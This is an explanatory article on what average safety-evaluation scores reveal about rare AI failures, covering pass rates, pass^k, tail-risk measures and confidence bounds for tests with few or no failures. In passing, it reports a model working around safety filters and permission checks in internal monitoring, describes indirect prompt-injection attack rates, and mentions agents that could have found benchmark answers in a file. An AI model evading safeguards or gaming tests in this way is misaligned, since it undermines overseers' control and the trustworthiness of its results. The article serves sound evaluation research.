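# What average evaluation scores tell decision makers about rare AI failures

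## Safety evaluations, their scores and the people who act on them

A safety evaluation is a test in which someone runs an AI system on chosen inputs and counts how often it does something unwanted. For example, a chatbot might explain how to injure someone, or an agent (a model that uses software tools as well as writing replies) might delete a user's files. Developers run most of these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and outside firms run others. Most people see the results as a percentage, or as a score between 0 and 1, in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. Executives, officials and customers use these averages to decide what to do with the model, although the failures that worry them most are rare.

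### How a test becomes a number

An evaluation requires a set of inputs, a system with fixed settings, a grader (the person or model that labels each output as a failure or not) and a rule for counting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one language model with different safeguards, describes a typical case. Anthropic sent the model single requests that were harmful or clearly broke the company's usage policy, across 16 policy areas and in seven languages. A grader then judged whether each reply had helped with the harm. The "harmless response rate" is the share of prompts where the reply had not helped. It was 94.67% through the API, the interface that other companies use to build the model into their products, and 99.53% on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, where a system prompt (a standing set of instructions) precedes every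 conversation.

The harmless response rate is a pass rate: the share of test cases in which the system behaved acceptably. If each acceptable reply scores 1 and each failure scores 0, the pass rate is also the mean score,

pass rate = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n,

where n is the number of cases and each x is 0 or 1. Subtracting it from 100% gives the observed failure rate, here 5.33% on the API and 0.47% on claude.ai. So the same model failed about eleven times as often without the consumer site's instructions. Strictly, then, the figure describes a model in a particular configuration. Neither configuration was quite what a customer gets, either, because Anthropic ran both tests without the real-time filters and monitoring that it adds in production.

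A failure rate also needs a unit. It is the probability of a defined failure per query, per conversation or per task, and the rate observed in a test is an estimate of that probability. In Anthropic's tests of longer exchanges, a second model plays a user who tries to steer the conversation towards harm, and the conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. On child safety, Fable 5.1 passed 99.90% of the single harmful requests on the API but only 84% of the conversations, plus or minus six points. A conversation gives the model more chances to fail, and the simulated user keeps pushing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results from similar simulated conversations about mental health, but as the share of the assistant's messages that comply with policy. A conversation with one bad reply out of ten would score 90% on OpenAI's measure and fail on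 Anthropic's.

The grader can also be wrong. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists automated scoring, a second language model acting as judge, and human assessment as possible grading methods. It warns that a judge model can repeat the same classification mistake, and it recommends that people check samples of the judge's work. OpenAI found a similar problem with GPT-5.5, which scored 0.868 on hateful content where its predecessor had scored 0.943. Staff traced much of the drop to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. The translations had been labelled as violations, but OpenAI's policies allow them.

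Anthropic deliberately errs on the strict side to see more of the ways a model might fail. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name the injection dose a user had asked for, then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Many of the flagged replies about drugs discouraged their use. They still count as failures and lower the pass rate as much as a reply that did real damage. This is the reason to keep severity (how much harm a failure does) separate from frequency.

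System cards often report a margin of error with the rate, because a second set of similar prompts would give a slightly different result. In the Canadian institute's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on similar questions is 74% to 89%. The margin needs to be calculated more carefully when there are very few failures or none.

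### Hard prompts and ordinary prompts

The kind of claim a failure rate can support depends on how evaluators choose the inputs. Many published tests use difficult inputs on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* explains that recent models did almost perfectly on the company's standard set of disallowed requests, so the set was no longer useful for detecting small changes. OpenAI therefore built a harder set from challenging examples from real use, focusing on cases where its existing models were not yet responding ideally.

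GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 for harassment on that harder set, so it failed in 17.8% of cases. OpenAI also estimated how often the model would produce harassment in typical use. It took recent conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the new replies automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns, or roughly one in 1,800, would potentially violate the harassment policy.

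Both figures can be right, because most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with harassment and give the model little occasion to produce any, while the hard set consists of conversations that do give it occasion and that earlier models handled badly. A reader who takes the 17.8% as a forecast will overestimate harassment in ordinary use about three hundredfold. Someone who sees only the 0.056% may conclude that the model copes well when a user tries to get abuse out of it, but the hard set suggests otherwise. OpenAI says that error rates on its difficult tests do not represent average traffic, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning and also applies it to tests for users under 18.

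Attack tests are even less like ordinary use. The security firm Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that expects persistent attackers needs this figure, but the figure doesn't measure how often an office assistant will fail when nobody is attacking it.

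To forecast how many failures a deployment will produce, one needs the failure rate on typical inputs and the exposure, which is the number of queries, conversations or tasks over a stated period. When Anthropic monitored its own internal use, it caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That could still be up to 100 cases per million completions, and how serious that is depends on what happened in them.

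### Who reads the scores, and for what

Executives at the company that built the model have to decide whether to release it, to whom, and with which safeguards. In September 2026 Anthropic made these decisions for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, partly on the basis of test results. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. Based on these scores, other tests and outside experts' ratings, the company judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare specialists needed to make a new one. It then released Fable 5.1 to everyone, with filters that block dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity, and gave only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1. In November it kept the same division for the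 next version (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The virology scores measure what a model can do, not how often it misbehaves. Fable 5.1's harmless response rate on the API was 94.67%, down from 96.34% for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's previous release. Anthropic describes this as a gap of almost two percentage points, but it means that Fable 5.1 failed nearly 50% more often. The company attributed most of the gap to requests about illegal substances, noted that the system prompt on claude.ai substantially reduced the problem, and went ahead with the release. That may well have been reasonable, given how strict the grading was, but nobody could have judged it from the percentage alone, without further evidence such as the transcripts that Anthropic's staff had.

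Officials outside the company usually see much less. They have to decide whether a model belongs in a stricter legal category, whether the developer has assessed its risks properly, and whether to step in. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, point out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act already uses benchmark performance to classify models by risk. They fear that tests which miss what matters for safety will reassure regulators about unsafe systems, or lead them to restrict safe ones. Their brief deals mainly with inflated claims about ability, such as claiming "graduate-level reasoning" based on a multiple-choice exam. But the check they propose, comparing what the developer claims with what it tested, also applies to safety scores with little change. For example, the claim that a model passed 99.9% of its developer's tests is different from the claim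 that it will rarely do serious harm in a particular hospital.

Corporate buyers use the scores for a narrower purpose, to decide whether to adopt a system, for which tasks, and with what checks of their own. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, wrote its guide for outside evaluators partly because businesses will need their help with these decisions. A buyer who builds on Anthropic's API does not automatically get the instructions that produced 99.53% on claude.ai, and Anthropic encourages such developers to write their own safety instructions. Which of the two published rates is closer to that of the buyer's future product depends on the instructions and checks the buyer adds.

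Evaluators have limited time and money, so they cannot serve all these readers equally well. The French institute INESIA advises them to settle first which decision a test should inform, according to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute. The Canadian institute would also vary the detail by audience. Developers may need the full findings, including the vulnerabilities, while the public version would leave out whatever could help an attacker. The people furthest from the test therefore have to rely most on the summary figure.

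### A running example

Suppose evaluators test a model on 2,000 prompts and it fails on two, for a pass rate of 99.9%. Neither failure is severe, where "severe" means that even one case would matter to whoever approves the release. After release, the model will handle 5 million conversations a month.

Real tests can have fewer or more than 2,000 cases. Anthropic's new suite on influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion) has 160 conversations, ten for each of 16 scenarios, while OpenAI used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to simulate how GPT-6 Astra would behave among the company's own staff. Two thousand is a convenient figure in between, large enough for a 99.9% score to seem like a solid finding.

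The example assumes that the 2,000 prompts are like a random sample from the same pool as the 5 million conversations, with each prompt standing for one conversation. This assumption is generous. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models?* stresses that tests must reflect real user interactions, and the hard sets described above are not meant to be typical. OpenAI's replayed conversations are meant to be typical, but OpenAI still reports that user traffic drifts over time and that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. The assumption will have to be relaxed later, but for now it removes the most obvious complaint about the test, that the evaluators asked the wrong questions, and leaves only the difficulties that come from the score itself.

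There are three questions to ask about the 99.9%.

1. What does the score contain? This is a matter of arithmetic. Taken at face value, the failure rate of 0.1% means about 5,000 failures a month, but the percentage alone gives neither the 5 million conversations needed to work that out nor any indication of how bad the failures would be. The absence of severe failures among 2,000 prompts is a separate piece of evidence, and a weaker one than it looks.
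2. What do readers infer from it? An executive may read 99.9% as "practically never", or may think straight away of the 5 million conversations and ask for a count. No calculation can settle which of these is more common. It takes evidence about how people actually read such figures, and the evidence does not all point one way.
3. Would another format serve them better? One could report the expected number of failures per month with a range around it, and list severe failures separately. Some developers already publish parts of this, as OpenAI did with its estimate for harassment in typical use. But a fuller report can confuse its readers too, or suggest a precision that the test never had.

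The effect of a score on the people who read it can't be worked out from the arithmetic alone. Leaving out the number of conversations does a great deal of harm if an official doesn't know it is missing, but little if the official always asks for it.

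## What an average score leaves out

Very different sets of outcomes can produce the same pass rate. If an agent succeeds on 99% of its tasks, a reader can estimate how many tasks will fail, but not which ones or how much damage each failure will do.

### Three agents that succeed 99% of the time

Suppose a company wants an agent to handle refunds and booking changes, and has three candidates. Each succeeds 99% of the time.

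- The predictable agent fails every time on one kind of request, say bookings in two currencies, which make up 1% of the total. It gets everything else right.
- The erratic agent can fail on anything. Every run of every task has a 1% chance of going wrong, and a second try has a fresh 1% chance.
- The destructive agent fails at random and just as rarely, but whenever it fails it deletes customer records.

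Each agent will fail about 100 times over 10,000 requests, but the company would treat them differently. Once it knows that the predictable agent fails on two-currency bookings, it can send those to human staff, and the failures stop. The erratic agent has no such weak spot. Staff could retry its failed requests and would nearly always succeed, but only if they noticed the failures. A retry can't undo the damage the destructive agent does, so the company needs good backups or has to take away the agent's permission to delete anything.

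The model in the running example, which failed on two of 2,000 prompts, could be predictable or erratic. Running each prompt once can't show which, but running the two failed prompts ten more times each would help a lot. A model that always fails on those prompts will fail all 20 times, while one that fails at random on 0.1% of runs has a 98% chance of passing all 20. The extra runs wouldn't show how often the other 1,998 prompts might produce a failure on a second try. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes this point about safety testing in general, where evaluators search for inputs that elicit harm and neglect the rare harmful output from an input that usually gets a safe one.

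### Success every time, or at least once

A measure called pass^k ("pass hat k") distinguishes predictable agents from erratic ones. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests customer-service agents, defined it as the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged across tasks. The paper contrasted it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds. Programmers use pass@k for code generation, where automatic tests can pick out an attempt that works, but a customer who wants a refund has no such tests to pick out a successful attempt.

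If p is the agent's chance of success on a given task, then

pass^k = the average over tasks of pᵏ

pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

When k = 1, pass^k and pass@k both equal the ordinary mean. The predictable agent always succeeds on 99% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so when k = 10 it still scores 99% on both measures. The erratic agent has a 99% chance of success on every task, so its pass^10 is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and its pass@10 is practically indistinguishable from 100%. The predictable agent therefore scores higher on pass^10 and the erratic agent scores higher on pass@10, although their means are identical.

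If an agent's mean score is m, then pass^k, the average chance that it succeeds on all k attempts at a task, must lie between mᵏ and m. The lower limit applies when the agent is equally likely to succeed on every task. At a mean of 99%, pass^10 can be between 90% and 99%, and pass^100 can be between 37% and 99%. Because the range widens with repetition, the average becomes less useful for predicting whether an agent will avoid mistakes the longer people rely on it for the same job.

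Real agents vary widely in how consistently they complete the same task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. An attempt counted as a success only if it left the company's records in the right state, with nothing missing or extra. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.50% of attempts and completed 47.53% of tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3 was about nine points behind on average success, at 57.37%, but about 30 points behind on tasks completed all 20 times, at 17.60%.

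If Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of completing each task, it would have completed almost none of them 20 times in a row. Many of its failures must therefore be concentrated in particular tasks, which makes it more like the predictable agent. Qwen3.8-27B is more like the erratic one. It solved 89.35% of tasks at least once, and a developer who saw only that figure would think it was nearly finished. But it solved only 10.93% every time, so its results varied from run to run on 78% of the tasks.

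Some agents are consistent on part of a test. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each analytical task. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 and pass@3 were equal, which means it either passed all three attempts at a task or failed all three. Three attempts are too few to rule out an occasional failure, though.

### The mean of the worst outcomes

The destructive agent has the same pass^10 as the erratic one, because pass^k treats all failures alike. To tell these two apart, one has to record how bad each outcome was and then look at the tail, the rare and usually worst end of the distribution. Conditional value at risk, a measure familiar from finance, is the mean of the worst fraction of outcomes. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formal version. Let Z be the quality of an outcome, with low values bad, and let α be the fraction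 of interest, say 5%. Then

VaR = the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) is at least α

CVaR = the mean of Z over the outcomes with Z ≤ VaR

Value at risk (VaR) is the cut-off where the worst fraction of outcomes begins, and CVaR is the average over that fraction. If many outcomes tie at the cut-off, as they do with pass/fail results, the average includes only enough of the tied outcomes to make up the fraction.

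Suppose harm is measured in hours of repair work. The destructive agent fails once in 100 runs, and restoring the records takes 20 hours. A clumsy agent fails on 20 runs out of 100, and each failure takes an hour to fix. Both agents cause 20 hours of repair work, a mean of 0.2 hours per run. In the worst 5% of runs, however, the mean is 1 hour for the clumsy agent and (20 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 4 hours for the destructive agent. In the worst 1%, the means are 1 hour and 20 hours. The clumsy agent has a much lower pass rate, 80% against 99%, but a company that can't tolerate losing its records might still prefer it.

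The table applies these measures to the original three agents, assuming that an ordinary failure takes an hour to repair.

| | Predictable | Erratic | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| pass^10 | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| pass@10 | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Mean success rate on the worst 1% of tasks | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| Mean repair time in the worst 1% of runs | 1 hour | 1 hour | 20 hours |

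The last two rows both average only the worst fraction of results. Averaging the worst tasks shows where the predictable agent is weak, and averaging the most harmful single runs shows which agent is destructive.

A weakness of this measure is that someone has to choose the fraction. When all the harm lies inside the worst 5%, the mean of that 5% is just 20 times the overall mean. If the destructive agent deleted records once in 10,000 runs, the average loss across its worst 5% of runs would be 2.4 minutes, which sounds harmless. Averaging only the worst 0.01% would reveal the deletion, but 0.01% of a 2,000-case test is less than one case.

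Researchers have begun to measure language models' worst results as well as their averages. *SHARP* (2026) averaged social harm, such as bias and unfairness, over the worst 5% of prompts, and models with similar average risk differed clearly on this measure. Some low scores may reflect refusals, though, since a model can do well by declining to answer. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) reports percentiles of harm across 700 harmful prompts, up to the 99th, alongside the share of responses that a classifier flagged. A percentile shows where the worst cases begin, but not how bad they get. "Harm" in this test is also the classifier's estimate of the probability that a response is harmful, so a mild but obvious violation can score higher than a dangerous one that is harder to classify.

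### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure many of these differences at once in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They surveyed how aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control assess their systems, and drew from this four dimensions of reliability, which they divided into twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher values are better.

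| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; use of time and money |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Tool faults; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
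| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance; harm severity |

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The Brier score combines the two. Predictability here means how well the agent's own confidence predicts its success, so an agent that always fails on two-currency bookings could still score badly if it were confident each time.

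Outcome consistency for one task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The predictable agent scores 1 and the erratic agent 0.96. The difference is small, even though the erratic agent will fail at least once on a tenth of its tasks if it attempts each one ten times. The preprint's formula wrongly gave 0 to every task with mixed results, and the authors corrected it after four readers spotted the mistake.

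The February 2026 preprint covered 14 models released over 18 months. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months. The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because others had found errors in the other 24.

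The team ran each agent on every task five times under the same conditions, turning off deliberate randomness where the model allowed it. It also reworded the instructions in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed the format of the data. Afterwards it asked the agents how confident they were and had a language model judge whether they had broken any rules.

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Overall reliability, the average of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores, improved moderately on *τ-bench* and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run. They handled broken tools well but reworded instructions less well. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration improved in recent models, but on GAIA they became no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

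Princeton's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, includes GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, which were added for the final version. All four are noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The Princeton team also blocked several ways agents could have found the GAIA answers, including a file that contained them. The tracker has no results for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

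Reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy partly because of how it is scored. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. An agent that fails consistently gets credit for consistency, so weak agents start with high scores and have less room to improve. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, better than ten of the other fourteen. The scoring method doesn't explain why the latest models made no progress on GAIA, where they had plenty of room left.

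Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan raise a related objection themselves in *New Paper*, their post about the preprint. Reliability can rise more slowly than accuracy and still rise fast, and a straight line through their data would reach 100% in three years. They doubt reliability will get there that soon, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. The evidence is also limited to two benchmarks, with only one way of connecting models to tools on each.

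### Why safety stays out of the overall score

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of overall reliability because serious violations are rare and an average would hide them. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. They treat any decline in safety as violating a separate, hard constraint.

Yet their safety score is itself an average. They define it as

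safety = 1 − P(violation) × mean severity of violations

and count a minor violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. Take an agent that causes the worst possible harm in 1% of tasks. Its score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99 as well. If the authors had included safety in the overall score with equal weight, an agent with 0.87 on the other three dimensions would have risen to 0.90 thanks to its 0.99 for safety, catastrophes and all.

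Keeping the safety score separate is therefore not enough, because a company that required a safety score of at least 0.99 would accept both agents. The severity weights add to the problem. One severe violation counts as much as four minor ones, even if the severe one deletes a database and each minor one only puts a list in the wrong order.

Publishing the two parts of the score separately helps. The agent that causes the worst harm would have 0.99 for compliance but 0 for harm severity, where 1 is best, which is clearly a bad result. Two real agents on the tracker both have 0.98 for safety and 0.96 for compliance, but their harm-severity scores are 0.71 and 0.45, so the second agent's average violation was nearly twice as severe. The harm-severity score is still a mean, so a mixture of minor and severe violations can score the same as a set of medium ones. For *τ-bench*, the paper avoids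 this problem by also counting violations at each level of severity. The most common were financial errors such as wrong charges, while severe violations were rare. However, five runs of 26 tasks make only 130 runs, and an agent that does severe damage once in a thousand runs would probably complete all 130 without doing any.

### Averages over different systems

An average over several products can mislead in a simpler way, because nobody uses the average product. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products and reported the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). Its contractor asked the products questions worded exactly like popular Google searches. In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics, such as deadlines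 and required steps, were wrong or outdated.

The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven products answered the same number of these questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. A voter who took the 14% average as the risk would have overestimated it for most of the products and greatly underestimated it for Claude and Copilot. An official also could not use the average to work out how many voters were getting wrong answers, because that requires weighting each product's rate by its use.

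The errors also varied in severity, and the results varied by language. Errors in 5.9% of the answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline, but more than half of the wrong answers were less serious. When the researchers asked the same voting questions in Spanish, the products refused, returned an error or gave no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% in English.

According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the API. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web responses and found them similar. The objection is worth checking, given how much Claude's harmless response rate depended on the system prompt in Anthropic's own tests. But even if the true figure for Claude were lower,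 the 14% would not show how the products differed.

### When an average is enough

Almost everyone reports averages, and for good reasons. Anyone can calculate one, and most people have some idea what it means. Two developers who run the same test can compare results without first agreeing on how many attempts to require or how to weigh a lost database against a rude reply.

Averages are also statistically stable because they use every case. In a test of 2,000 cases, the mean of the worst 1% uses only 20, so its margin of error is about ten times as wide, even if the bad outcomes vary no more than the rest. Estimating pass^10 directly takes at least ten runs of every task, or 20,000 runs instead of 2,000. An evaluator with a fixed budget would have to test far fewer tasks and might miss the predictable agent's weak spot.

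For some decisions, the average is the right number. The expected number of failures depends only on the average and how many tasks the agent handles, whether the agent is predictable, erratic or destructive. If each failure costs about the same small amount and the company can fix it, the average is all the company needs to set a budget. This assumes that the company's tasks resemble the tested ones. If two-currency bookings make up 30% of its business, for example, the predictable agent will fail on 30% of its requests.

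A pass rate also works well for detecting regressions when a developer runs the same test on successive versions of a model. For example, GPT-5.5's lower average on hateful content prompted OpenAI's staff to look for a cause, but they had to read the individual cases to investigate it. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, accepts pass/fail labels where the thing measured is stable and suits the decision rule, but finds them too coarse when the same failure could come from inability, a refusal, a broken tool or an ambiguous policy, each of which needs a different repair.

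Human review makes an average more useful too. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate can be a helpful assistant if a person approves its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. Review only helps if the reviewer can see the failure. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid changes to the records, so reading the agent's final message would not have been enough to catch them.

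The kind of failure can still matter when accuracy is very high. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that accuracy would have to reach between 99.9% and 99.999% before it stopped mattering for agents working alone where the stakes are high. In the running example of 5 million conversations a month, the lower figure would mean 5,000 failures a month and the higher one 50. Fifty wrong refunds a month would be a minor expense for a company of that size, but fifty deletions of customer records would probably lead it to withdraw the agent.

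## What a test with few or no failures can rule out

In the running example, the model answered 2,000 prompts without a severe failure. Many models that occasionally fail severely would produce the same result as a model that never does. The size of the test largely determines how often such a model could fail and still have a fair chance of passing.

### The rule of three

Suppose the model has a probability p of failing severely in any one conversation, and the prompts are independent, so that the result on one has no bearing on the next. The model passes a single prompt with probability 1 − p and n prompts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

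(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 2,000 clean prompts, both the exact formula and the shortcut give 0.15%, or one conversation in 667. A model with that failure rate would fail severely about 7,500 times in a month of 5 million conversations and would still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing the test.

Doctors call the shortcut the rule of three. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) popularised it in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. Some statistics programs give a slightly higher bound, 0.18% for 2,000 clean prompts, because they allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end of the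 range, even though the lower end can't be wrong when it is zero (GraphPad, *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*).

For each rate of severe failure, the table gives the chance that a model would still pass all 2,000 prompts, and the number of prompts it would have to pass without a failure to rule out that rate.

| True rate of severe failure | Chance of a clean test with 2,000 prompts | Clean prompts needed to rule the rate out |
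|---|---|---|
| 1% | practically none | 299 |
| 0.1% | 14% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 82% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 98% | 299,572 |

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues from figures like these that safety tests are more useful than some critics think, provided the failure is common enough. Seven of the eight public test sets Kaur examined have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%.

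The upper bound on the failure rate is much higher for a single category of a test than for the whole test. If Anthropic's suite on influence operations produced no failures in its 160 conversations, failure rates up to 1.9% would still be possible. For any one scenario, which has only ten conversations, the bound would be 26%.

Evaluators can easily report this bound alongside their results. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), a paper on turning written requirements into formal engineering models, reports no failures in 604 cases and, with 95% confidence, a true failure rate below about 0.5%. It limits the claim to cases from the same mixture as the test cases.

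### Two failures, and why the usual formula breaks down

The model also had two ordinary failures in the 2,000 prompts. The Clopper-Pearson interval, the standard exact method for such a count, gives a range of compatible failure rates from 0.012% to 0.36%. At the lowest rate, there would be a 2.5% chance of two or more failures, and at the highest, a 2.5% chance of two or fewer. The highest rate is thirty times the lowest, although the interval looks very narrow when written as a pass rate of 99.64% to 99.99%.

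Most published error bars come from a simpler formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error, which for pass/fail results is

SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

where p̂ is the observed rate, and then going 1.96 standard errors either side of p̂. Here the standard error is 0.07%, and the interval for the failure rate runs from −0.04% to 0.24%. The lower end is impossible, since it corresponds to a pass rate of 100.04%, and the upper end is a third too low. For severe failures, where p̂ is zero, the standard error is zero too. The formula then gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved that the model never fails severely.

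The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent results scatter around the true value in a symmetrical bell curve. A count of failures that is nearly always 0, 1 or 2 can't scatter symmetrically, because it can't fall below zero. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They accept the formula for tests with thousands of questions.

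Even thousands of prompts may be too few when failures are rare, because the interval's reliability depends on how many failures one can expect to see. Bowyer and colleagues spread their simulated models' true scores evenly between 0% and 100%, so few were very close to either end. If the true failure rate is 0.01%, 82% of tests with 2,000 prompts will show no failures, and each of those will produce an interval from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate. The supposed 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 18% of the time.

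Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, and consider the Clopper-Pearson interval somewhat too cautious. The Wilson interval is quick to calculate and gives 0.027% to 0.36% for two failures in 2,000. Its upper end, which matters most for safety, is almost the same as Clopper-Pearson's in this case.

### What one believed before the test

A 95% upper bound of 0.15% doesn't mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.15%. To get such a probability one needs a prior, a statement of how plausible each failure rate was before the test, which Bayes' theorem then combines with the results. Statisticians often describe the prior with two numbers, a and b, which work like a failures and b successes seen beforehand. After k failures in n prompts, the expected failure rate is

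(a + k) / (a + b + n)

With a = b = 1, every failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible before the test. Two failures in 2,000 then give an expected rate of 3/2,002, or 0.15%, and a 95% interval from 0.03% to 0.36%. The choice of prior has little effect on the upper end of this interval, but it has a large effect when a test finds no failures.

| Prior | Expected rate after 2,000 clean prompts | 95% upper bound |
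|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 0.050% | 0.15% |
| a = ½, b = ½ | 0.025% | 0.096% |
| a = 1, b = 9,999 | 0.008% | 0.025% |

The first two priors are common choices for people who want to assume as little as possible, but one gives an upper bound 50% higher than the other. The third suits someone who already expected about one severe failure in 10,000 conversations. The test lowered that person's upper bound only from 0.030% to 0.025%, so nearly all of their confidence came from the prior.

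Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, defend priors of this third kind. In their example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, a dye used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new dye has caused none in its first 167 patients. By the rule of three, the new dye's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old one's. Winkler and colleagues object that the rule leaves out what is already known, such as the old dye's record. They start instead from an expected risk of 0.15%, with a 95% chance that it is below 0.75%, and arrive at an upper bound of 0.11%.

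Their argument is good when the prior rests on solid experience, as it might with a dye that closely resembles the old one. Their prior also had only the weight of 28 patients, so several reactions among the 167 would have corrected it. But a result with no failures can't show that a prior was too optimistic, because an optimist would expect one. A developer that wants to release its model has a reason to be optimistic, so an official who reads a Bayesian bound also needs to know the prior.

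### When 2,000 prompts are fewer than 2,000 tests

Evaluators often write a template, such as a request for a dangerous recipe, and then vary the wording or the details. If the model handles one version well, it will probably handle the others well too, so each further version adds less information than a fresh prompt. The usual correction is to divide the number of prompts by the design effect,

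design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0, two variants are no more alike than any two prompts. If it is 1, all the variants of a template pass or fail together.

If the 2,000 prompts are 100 templates with 20 variants each, and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The prompts then count as about 190 independent tests, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.6% instead of 0.15%. Kaur warns that this is a rough shortcut, because the correction was designed for margins of error around an average, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate. With the same numbers, that model gives an upper bound of about 0.8%, still more than five times the original.

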